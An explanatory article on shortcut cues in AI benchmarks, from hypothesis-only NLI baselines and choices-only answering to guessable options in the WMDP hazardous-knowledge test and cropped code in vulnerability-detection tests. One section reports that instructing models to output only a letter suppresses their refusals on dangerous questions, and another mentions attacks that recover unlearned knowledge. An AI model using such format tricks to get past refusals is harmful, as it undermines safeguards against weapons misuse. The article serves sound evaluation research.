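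In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, known as a *hypothesis-only baseline*. It correctly labeled about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts. Always choosing the most common label would score about 34% and 35%, respectively. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) recount in *Judging by the Cover* that later work found the same weakness across ten such datasets. In FEVER, a fact-checking test, the claim alone was often enough to predict the verdict, mainly because of negations in the claim.

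Some models have used individual words as cues to the answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how BERT, a language model from 2018, did this with the word "not" in a test of argument comprehension. Models did poorly on items that researchers had rewritten so that such words would mislead them.

Reporters put the main points of a news story first, so a program can produce a good summary by copying the opening sentences, without understanding the article. In 2017, See, Liu and Manning reported that copying the first three sentences scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, while their own best network scored 39.5. Reading comprehension models can also learn to rely on position. In 2020, Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on questions whose answers lay in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 score was 37.5%, and a correction for answer position raised it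 to 81.6%. Because they deliberately skewed the training data, the result shows that a model readily learns a position cue, but it doesn't measure how much such cues inflate ordinary scores.

### How the right option comes to stand out

Writers may lengthen the right option to make it indisputable, as in the question about bridges in the first section. They may also qualify it with words such as "usually", while a wrong option can be short and blunt.

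The right option can also be the odd one out, because writers often produce several wrong options by varying one idea. In the original version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a test-taker could eliminate the options that paraphrased one another and pick the one left over. After Turner and Kurzeja demonstrated this in 2025, the test's makers released a version with one true and one false answer per question.

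*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from a school science test. The question asks which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only object that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle.

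Position is a cue if the right option appears in one place more often than in others. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes for candidate judges. Always choosing A scores 28.9% on these questions, and always choosing D scores 21.5%. Choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words scores 30.1%. None of these rules gains much over the 25% expected by chance, so a professional exam can be nearly free of simple cues.

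### Six features of an answer

Namjoo and colleagues tested how much the wording of answers in the two-option TruthfulQA reveals about which are correct. They described each answer by six features that carry no information about its topic: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and the share of its words that are distinct. For example, "No, a broken mirror will probably not bring bad luck" opens with a negation, contains two negations and one hedge, and has ten words, all distinct, with an average length of 4.2 letters.

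The researchers then trained a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, to label each answer as true or false. They trained it on four-fifths of the test's 790 answer pairs and evaluated it on the rest, in rotation, always keeping the two answers of a pair together. Without receiving any questions, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where chance is 50%. It ranked a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one 71.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.715).

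Negation contributed the most to accuracy. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2%.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer often suits a question about a misconception. For example, the correct answer to "What happens to you if you break a mirror?" is that nothing happens. The cue is still a problem if people read the score as a general measure of truthfulness, because a model that habitually denies things would do well on these questions and fail on claims that sound unlikely but are true.

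The researchers ran the same six features on 13 other datasets. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Texts to classify | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Correct and made-up answers | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Correct and made-up medical answers | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | True and false answers | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Hypotheses | 62.2% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Hypotheses | 55.8% | 0.591 |
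| FEVER | Factual claims | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | Right and wrong options | 75.0% | 0.542 |
| PIQA | Right and wrong options | 50.2% | 0.509 |

AUC is a better measure than accuracy for OpenBookQA, which has three wrong options for every right one, so labelling every option wrong gives 75% accuracy. A low AUC does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts, since it covers only these six features. On SNLI, classifiers that use the six features do much worse than classifiers trained on the words of the hypotheses.

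HaluEval QA tests whether a model can recognise answers that a language model made up for the benchmark. The made-up answers average 11.2 words, and the correct ones average 2.3. The shorter answer is therefore usually correct, the reverse of the length cue in exams. Removing the length and regularity features lowers the AUC to 0.544. The later HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA and has the same flaw. In MedHallu, word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, and other features also contribute.

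A related problem affects *probes*, classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Some probes are used to detect answers that a source document doesn't support. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* reports that on a set of questions about long financial documents, the answer alone provided 80.6% of one such probe's above-baseline signal. Most of the probe's apparent ability to check answers against the document therefore didn't depend on the document.

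TruthfulQA's main cue lies in a few words. The cues in the fake news collection from the first section are spread over far more words. When Verma deleted the 1,000 words the classifier relied on most, F1 was still 0.926.

### Current models without the question

Language models can use far more than six features. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested twelve models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, giving them only the answer options, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test with mostly four options per question. Reasoning before answering significantly raised these scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

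Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, gave 17 older open models the answer choices from six benchmarks without the questions. They left out chat models, which may refuse to answer when there is no question. The highest score was 74.9%, by InternLM-2.5-7B on HellaSwag, compared with 89.2% when it was given the full item. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most likely continuation of a short scene. A program wrote the wrong continuations, so a model may simply recognise the one that a person wrote.

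Ovcharov's results on the judges' exam include newer models and separate what a model reads in the options from its preference for a position. If a model picks position j with frequency qⱼ and the right answer is there with frequency gⱼ, the habit alone earns

habit score = q_A·g_A + q_B·g_B + q_C·g_C + q_D·g_D

Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the questions, B to almost none, C to 7% and D to 1%. On the questions used for this comparison, the right answer was A 29.0% of the time, C 24.1% and D 22.3%. Choosing letters at the model's rates, regardless of the question, would therefore score about 0.92 × 29.0 + 0.07 × 24.1 + 0.01 × 22.3 = 28.6%, or 28.7% using unrounded figures. The model scored 29.2%, only 0.5 percentage points higher, so its letter preferences account for most of what looks like a small leak.

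| Model | Choices-only score | Habit score | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

These figures understate the leak because they cover only the 8,128 questions left after Ovcharov removed those that a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could reliably answer without seeing the question text. GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on a sample of the removed questions with the text hidden. Weighted by the size of the two groups, its score on the whole exam is roughly 60% with the question text hidden and about 96% with it shown.

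A second check moved the right answer to each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracies at those positions must add up to 100%, however strongly it prefers one of them. Sonnet 4.6 had a very large position bias, scoring 12.2% when the right answer was A and 65.0% when it was D. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, and GPT-5.6's added up to 201%, so both models were getting information from the options themselves.

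### Memory, knowledge and inference

If a model scores 60% without the question and always choosing the longest option scores 28%, the gap suggests that simple wording cues are not the main source of the model's score. The model could instead have memorised the item from its training data, use knowledge of the subject to recognise the true statement, or work out the question from the options.

Cao and colleagues suggest that models can answer from the choices alone because they remember particular sets of options. When they kept each correct option but replaced the wrong ones with options from other questions in the same subject, Qwen2-72B's choices-only score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They also trained LLaMA-3-8B on the test questions for 15 subjects of a Chinese exam benchmark. Its choices-only score rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on those subjects, but only from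 32.0% to 34.4% on 15 others.

The training experiment shows that contamination can produce choices-only success, but it doesn't establish that this happened in the surveyed models. The result of swapping the wrong options is ambiguous, because the swap also removes the clues a model would need to infer the question. Cues that generally separate right options from wrong ones, such as length, should have survived, since the new options were also wrong answers. Qwen2-72B still scored ten points above chance after the swap, and these cues may account for part of that margin.

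For the judges' exam, Ovcharov tested memory more directly by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to supply it word for word. An examiner invented that wording, so a model can hardly derive it from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the exam. But when answering blind, neither model did better on those questions than on the rest. The uncertainty is wide (for Gemini, from 20 points worse to 14 points better), so memory could still play a part.

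Knowledge of the law is a more likely explanation. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are to perform "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows Ukraine's Civil Code will recognise the first phrase without seeing the question. Ovcharov found no such leak in LEXam, another legal test, where options like "i and iii" mean nothing without the question.

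Balepur, Desai and Rudinger looked for inference in the models' written reasoning, sorting 180 choices-only answers to ARC questions by strategy. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, identified what the options had in common or guessed the question. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model then chose the right option, and 9% when it chose wrongly. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, although these samples passed several standard checks.

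In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues counted shortcuts by having three leading models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose correctly but guessed a different question. On TruthfulQA, the models chose correctly on 83% of items, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. Across the 12 benchmarks, that share ranged from 4% to 23%.

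The 6% is probably too low. TruthfulQA's answers are often full sentences that restate the question, so a model can choose an answer because it begins with "no" and still guess the question correctly afterwards. A model that had memorized the item would also guess the question, and the audit found 47% of TruthfulQA online. The 83% is too high for the reasons Balepur and colleagues give. The six-feature classifier has no factual knowledge and cannot infer a question, so its 68.9% can only come from wording, but this result doesn't show how much a language model uses the same cues.

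Whether the rest of the choices-only score is a fault depends on the skill the test is meant to measure. If a model can recognise the correct law without seeing the question, that only slightly undermines an exam of legal knowledge. Answering without the question is a much bigger problem in a test of reading or reasoning, because the model has skipped the part that was supposed to require the skill.

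### Reliance on cues when the question is present

In the BenchMarker audit, ten models scored lower on items with shortcuts (73%) than on the others (77%), averaged over the benchmarks. If the models relied on shortcuts in normal use, they would be expected to score higher on the items that have them. Removing those items also left the models' ranking unchanged. The score comparison is weak evidence, however, because the audit selects items whose question is hard to guess, and those may be harder or more vaguely written.

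Pacchiardi and colleagues split their items by whether simple classifiers could predict the answer. The classifiers' chance-corrected score (Cohen's κ) exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on a few, including a test of spatial inference. Among 11 families of language models, those from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the predictable items.

The researchers doubted this evidence mainly because the predictable items might simply be easier. Several families also had only two models, tested on five benchmarks, too little data to rule out an effect. They concluded that settling the matter would take experiments that change the cues.

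Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, using language models' internal representations, and tested them on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed. The true answers were plain statements, while the false ones opened with a negation, contained hedges and were longer. One false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50%, with the lowest at 26.7%. The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong. On another 131 pairs with natural wording, the nine scored between 53.4% and 67.9%.

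So a system trained on TruthfulQA can learn its style well enough to prefer falsehoods. The awkward phrasing of the reversed answers may have added to the confusion. The experiment also says little about a chatbot that takes the test without having trained on it. (The researchers used the same pairs to evaluate Audit-Prune, their method for removing the most revealing items.)

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests whether language models with no special training on the task work out who did what from grammar or from what usually happens. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a model can guess that the dog did the chasing because dogs usually chase cats. Other sentences have the same structure but describe unlikely events, such as a waiter delivering mail. Adding clauses makes both kinds of sentence harder to interpret.

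Three models without extended reasoning did about equally well on plausible and implausible short sentences, but the gap grew with each added clause and passed nine points at the deepest level. On questions about what someone did, they scored 78.8% on plausible sentences and 51.2% on implausible ones. On questions about what followed from someone's involvement, they scored lower on plausible sentences (14.8%) than on implausible ones (20.4%), apparently because they gave the likely outcome instead of the stated one.

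This is better evidence of reliance than a choices-only score, because the models had the full sentence and only its content changed. But some of the gap may reflect unfamiliar wording rather than implausibility. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, while a program made the others by swapping verbs, which produced odd phrases such as "the train pedaled past". A pilot with 24 people was too small to show whether human readers have the same difficulty.

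## Answer options that give away biological and chemical knowledge tests

The same cues occur in tests of hazardous knowledge, where people may read a high score as a sign of danger. One of the best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, has 3,668 public four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology (WMDP-Bio), 408 on chemistry (WMDP-Chem) and 1,987 on cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber).

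Publishing dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had experts write questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of dangerous knowledge. They take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but they don't treat a high score as proof that a model is unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. If the answer options give away the correct answers, a high score is even weaker evidence of danger, since the model may not have the knowledge either.

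Developers still report WMDP scores. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results on all three parts for the coding model CWM and three other open models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Chem results for 13 models, and xAI's model card for Grok 4.6 has a WMDP section.

Meta and Reflection both use WMDP scores to compare a new model with models already available to download. CWM scored 78.1% on WMDP-Bio, while the models it was compared with scored 83.2% to 86.4%. This contributed to Meta's conclusion that releasing CWM would add little risk. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP-Chem, where the 13 models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection rated Beam's chemical risk "Limited", and WMDP-Chem is the only benchmark it describes for that rating, alongside an outside evaluation.

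Even when every model can use a shortcut, it can hide part of a real difference in such comparisons. In the worked example from the first section, models with 40% and 60% skill score 15 points apart without the shortcut but only 10.5 with it. A new model that knows more than its predecessors can therefore look closer to them than it is.

### The longest option and "all of the above"

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported 46% in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because they measured length or settled ties differently. Both figures are far above the 25% expected by chance and the 27.8% that choosing the longest option scores on the Ukrainian judges' exam.

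Farrell and colleagues also found that options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are correct most of the time. The small model they studied, gemma-2b-it, tended to pick them regardless of the other options. It even picked "All of the above" when the researchers moved it to the top of the list, where the phrase no longer makes sense.

When shown the questions, gemma-2b-it scored 44.0% on WMDP-Bio, about the same as always choosing the longest option. Its score alone is therefore poor evidence of biological knowledge, though the model may not have followed that rule.

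To find questions whose answers the model really knew, Farrell and colleagues put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 of 1,273 questions that the model got right every time. Reordering removes lucky guesses and preferences for a letter, but it doesn't remove differences in length between the options. When they hid the question, the model still got 39 of the 172 right in all 24 orders, and 72 right in at least 20.

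WMDP-Cyber also shows signs of a length cue. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 of its questions in a study of *unlearning*, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. The longest option was correct for 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack raised the unlearned model's accuracy, and for one of the other seven (14%). The sample is too small to establish a pattern, but some of what looks like recovered knowledge after an attack could be a recovered ability to guess.

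### WMDP-Bio with the questions hidden

O'Brien and colleagues audited WMDP-Bio because they needed to measure how much a model did not know. They trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with potentially dangerous biology filtered out. If the options gave answers away, the models trained on filtered text would still get some questions right without the missing knowledge, and the filtering would look less effective than it was.

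O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 probably did not get its score by memorising the questions, because its reported training data ends in December 2023, about three months before WMDP became public. It scored slightly higher without the questions than O'Brien and colleagues' own unfiltered model, which is much smaller, did with the questions (52.79%).

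All three models chose correctly on 405 questions, or 31.81%. If each had guessed at random, all three would have been correct on (1/4)³ = 1.6% of questions, or about 20. If each had kept its actual accuracy but its successes had been independent of the others', all three would have been correct on 0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 = 14%, or about 179 questions. The models could therefore identify the answers from the options on mostly the same questions.

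O'Brien and colleagues labelled the 405 questions as exploitable through shortcuts and removed them. They call the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust. These are the scores of their own models, in percent:

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |
| Strong filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |

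The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist biology terms. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the final phase it also used a classifier, which restored some flagged documents.

The unfiltered model answered 297 shortcut questions and 375 robust ones correctly. That makes 672 of 1,273, or 52.79%, which is consistent with its headline score. The headline score is 9.6 points higher than its score on the robust questions alone.

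The three scores in the strong filter's row are inconsistent. The two partial scores correspond to 199 and 301 correct answers, for a total of 500, or 39.28%, but the reported total of 39.91% corresponds to 508. At least one of the three figures must be slightly wrong, though a difference of eight questions is too small to affect the main comparison. For example, if the whole error were in the shortcut column, the strong filter would have lowered that score by 22.2 points instead of 24.2.

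The robust subset still contains cues because a question stayed in if any of the three models got it wrong. Based on the totals, Llama 3.3 still answered about 34% of the 868 questions correctly from the answer options alone, compared with 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2. A stronger model would probably do better, as GPT-5.6 did on the judges' exam that Ovcharov had filtered with a weaker model.

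### What the shortcut questions measure

The filtered models' results are evidence against treating the 9.6 points as the amount by which guessable options inflated the score. If the unfiltered model had answered the shortcut questions from wording alone, removing biology from its training data should have made little difference to its score on them. Instead, that score fell by 24.2 points with the strong filter and 16.5 with the weak one, compared with 8.5 and 9.3 points on the robust questions.

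The shortcut questions also test knowledge. In one example that O'Brien and colleagues publish, the wrong options contradict textbook virology, so a student could pick out the true statement without reading the question. Success on choices-only tests raises the same issue in general. Here, it means the robust subset may understate what a model knows, because pruning removed questions that knowledge helps to answer.

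Scores fell further on the shortcut questions partly because they started higher. The unfiltered model scored 48.3 points above chance on the shortcut questions and 18.2 points above chance on the robust ones. The strong filter removed about half of each margin. The weak filter removed a third of the margin on the shortcut questions and half of the margin on the robust ones. Relative to their starting margins, the shortcut questions were no more sensitive to the missing biology than the robust ones, and they seem to have been less sensitive with the weak filter.

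The filtered models also allow a rough estimate of the inflation. The unfiltered model scored 30.1 points higher on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones. The weak filter reduced this advantage to 22.9 points and the strong filter to 14.5, so about a quarter to a half of it depended on the text the filters removed. If the rest came from wording, it would account for about 5 to 7 points of the overall score (14.5 or 22.9 points on 31.81% of the questions), compared with 9.6 if the whole advantage did.

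This estimate has several weaknesses. The filters didn't target general biology, so some of the remaining advantage may be ordinary knowledge. The robust questions also contain cues, which would make the estimate too low. And there are only 405 shortcut questions, so each score on them has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points.

A stronger model's score on the robust subset can be only so far below its overall score. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on WMDP-Bio in Meta's comparison, so even if it got all 405 shortcut questions right, it must have answered about 80% of the other 868 correctly. For CWM, which scored 78.1%, the same calculation gives at least 68%. Guessable options are therefore a bigger problem for weak models, and for models from which someone has tried to remove the knowledge, than for high-scoring models.

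### Scoring the answers one at a time

O'Brien and colleagues also built a completion-style version of WMDP-Bio, in which the model never sees the four options together. The evaluator presents the question four times, each time followed by a different answer, and calculates how probable the model finds the words of that answer. Longer answers contain more tokens (words or pieces of words), and multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller number, so the calculation uses an average:

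score of an answer = (1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens, and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Suppose one answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and another has six, each with a probability of 0.3. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −4.6 and −7.2, so the shorter answer would win without the correction. Dividing by n gives averages of −2.3 and −1.2, so the longer answer wins.

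This version has 1,076 questions. It leaves out 197 that make no sense without the full list of options, including those with an "All of the above" option, which O'Brien and colleagues identified using OpenAI's o3 model. The model being tested cannot compare the answers, so it cannot look for the longest or the odd one out. Wording may still have some influence, since the easily predicted later words of a long, fluent answer can raise its average probability.

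The filtered models scored at about chance on the completions. After correction for guessing, they scored 20% to 22% on the full multiple-choice test and 12% to 13% on its robust subset. The full test alone would suggest that the filters left a fair amount of hazardous knowledge behind, while the completions suggest that they left almost none. However, the completions may understate what the models know, because partial knowledge can help a model rule out a wrong option in a list but may not make the right answer the most probable one.

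The filtered models might also have done poorly because they had seen fewer exam questions in training. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from another benchmark, after removing documents that contained terms from the biology list. Both models gained only about two points on the robust subset, and the filtered model still scored well below the unfiltered one.

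Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that models can gain points without learning correct biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain false information and trained models on the results, hoping to remove more of the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models' scores often rose instead. They suspect that text that resembled biology was enough to help the models exploit cues in the test. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the rewritten papers may also have kept some correct facts.

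### Forcing a letter suppresses refusal

The answer format also affects whether a model refuses. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, every WMDP question in two forms. The multiple-choice form came with an instruction to output only the letter of the correct answer. For the open-ended form, the researchers removed the options and reworded questions that depended on them.

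Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended responses and Qwen in about 1%. Both almost never refused in multiple-choice form, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as other questions. A WMDP score therefore doesn't predict whether a model will refuse to give the same information in an open-ended response.

Epifantsev and colleagues traced the effect to the instruction to respond with a single letter, rather than to the options. They took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice, and measured the probability that its response would begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that". When the prompt contained only the question and its options, this probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05. An introductory sentence identifying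 the question as multiple choice had much less effect, leaving the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

They also looked for a cause inside the model by switching off the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to the answer letters. This lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of a refusal from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed little. These results support the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but most of the refusals did not come back, and the same intervention had no such effect in Qwen.

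Suppressing refusals is useful in a test of knowledge, because a model that refuses would otherwise look ignorant. Reflection's scoring of WMDP-Chem takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer, so even a model that would have refused gets a score. That score doesn't measure safe behavior, because a developer could train a model to refuse every dangerous request without changing its WMDP score.

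*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* measures what models know separately from their willingness to help. It uses the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Chem to estimate the knowledge of four models, because they almost never refused to answer it. To measure willingness, its researchers had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, with accuracies of 70% to 75%, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%.

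The same work shows how a WMDP threshold could guide decisions. If 60% accuracy were too dangerous, GPT-4o and o1 would be over the limit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%) would be under it. These accuracies are lower bounds on knowledge only if the options don't give the answers away, and O'Brien and colleagues audited only the biology questions.

### What newer biology tests do about guessable options

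WMDP's content is another reason to look for replacements. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way, and that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is much more informative because it tests practical laboratory know-how.

VCT also changes the answer format by requiring the model to select every correct statement, and no others, from a list of four to ten. With four statements there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible selections, so a random one is right 6.7% of the time. With ten there are 1,023, and the chance falls to 0.1%. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test use the same format.

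Under the stricter marking, choosing the longest statement is no longer enough, and weak cues in the wording are much less useful, though they still help. Suppose true statements tend to be more detailed, and this cue lets a model judge each statement correctly 70% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all five statements in a question right 17% of the time (0.7⁵), compared with 3% if it judged each by a coin toss.

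Meta's results show how differently the formats can turn out. Its own BioKnowledge Proxy test has 200 questions with one correct answer and another 100 with several. The table gives accuracy in percent, with VCT limited to questions without images:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | BioKnowledge, one answer | BioKnowledge, several answers | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 71.8 | 40.7 | 27.3 |
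| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 76.5 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 71.1 | 35.2 | 25.7 |
| CWM | 78.1 | 69.5 | 28.7 | 23.8 |

Scores are 31 to 41 points lower on the other kind of BioKnowledge question than on the single-answer kind. The gap does not measure how much the single-answer format gives away, because the questions also differ, the marking is stricter and guessing succeeds less often. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP-Bio but 13 points apart on VCT, although each VCT score has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points either way.

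VCT also has a human baseline. Experts scored 22%, about the same as CWM's 23.8%. On a later version, Beam scored 52.0% and experts scored 21.1%. These comparisons are more useful than the distance from chance, but they also have limits. On the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, for example, the experts answered only questions matched to their specialties, while the models answered all of them.

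World-Class Biology, another test in Reflection's report, has 96 questions about research scenarios and no answer options, so the model writes its own answers. Three language models mark each answer against an expert's explanation and a list of required points, and the majority decides. Beam scored 37.9%, compared with 14% for biologists with PhDs.

Removing the answer options removes their cues, but refusals then affect the score again. Beam refused to answer 4.9% of the time on World-Class Biology, and its accuracy on the rest was 39.8%. Excluding refusals changes Beam's accuracy only slightly, but if a model refuses more often, the questions it does answer could be much easier than the full set. Reflection therefore reports raw accuracy, the refusal rate and accuracy without refusals.

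## Cropped code in tests of hacking ability

A program consists of many blocks of code, called functions, that call one another. Evaluators often test whether a model can find security flaws, or *vulnerabilities*, by showing it a single function and asking whether that function is vulnerable. Someone has already decided where to look, as with a central crop in an image test. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *detection*, judging code that someone has selected, from *localization*, working out which code to select.

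An attacker who starts from a whole codebase must both find the vulnerable function and recognise the flaw in it. Suppose a model examines the right function in 20% of its searches and recognises the flaw in 90% of those cases. It then finds the flaw in 18% of searches, but it would score 90% on a test that gave it the function.

### What a single function can reveal

Cropping also removes information that a model may need. Suppose a function divides by a number its caller supplies. An attacker may be able to crash the program if a caller can pass the function a zero, but there is no vulnerability if every caller checks for zero first. The function's code is the same in both cases.

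Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning, and 88% of them treated the task as labelling single functions. They then spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable, and found that only 151 contained the flaw. Many of the others had been changed in the same repair for another reason, such as to supply a new argument to a function they called. None of the 151 could be judged without information from outside the function. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they could devise a setting in which the function would be vulnerable.

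This doesn't make the question pointless, since a function without a safety check is probably riskier than one with a check, and a good guess can beat chance. But it makes very high scores suspicious. To see where they might come from, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the number of times each word occurs in a function, with no code structure. They scored it on F1, calculated from precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that get flagged):

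F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares their results with the best published detectors. It adds the approximate F1 of a rule that flags every function, calculated from the share of functions labelled vulnerable:

| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Flag everything | Word counts only | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
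| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

BigVul is the clearest case, because word counts alone score close to the best detector and far above flagging everything. On Devign, flagging everything gets a higher F1 than the word counts, so accuracy is more informative. Always answering "secure" would be right about 52% of the time, while the word counts were right 63% of the time and the best detector 68%. The word counts therefore achieved about 70% of the best detector's gain over always answering "secure". On DiverseVul, they achieved almost no gain.

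These are partial-input baselines, so they show that Devign and BigVul are exploitable. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove the published detectors use the same cues.

### Pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions

In a stricter, paired test, the evaluator shows the model a vulnerable function and, separately, the repaired version, and gives credit only if the model flags the first and clears the second. The two versions share most of their text, so associating certain words with vulnerable code no longer helps much. PrimeVul introduced this design, and several other datasets followed.

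Many papers still report ordinary F1 on such data, which treats the two versions as unrelated items. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models on six sets of pairs. Across the 42 combinations of model and set, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, and only 0.16 with the share of pairs it got right.

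The mathematics of guessing explains why. A model that flags each function with probability p, whatever the code, has an expected F1 of

F1 = 2p / (1 + 2p)

This rises with p and reaches 0.67 when the model flags everything. The same guesser labels a pair correctly with probability p(1 − p), and reverses both labels just as often. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. This *net score* is zero for a guesser at any value of p.

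The table gives results for six of the models on 1,000 pairs. The last column applies the formula above to each model's overall rate of flagging:

| Model | Flagged both | Pair correct | Pair reversed | Net score | F1 | F1 from flag rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
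| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.4% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
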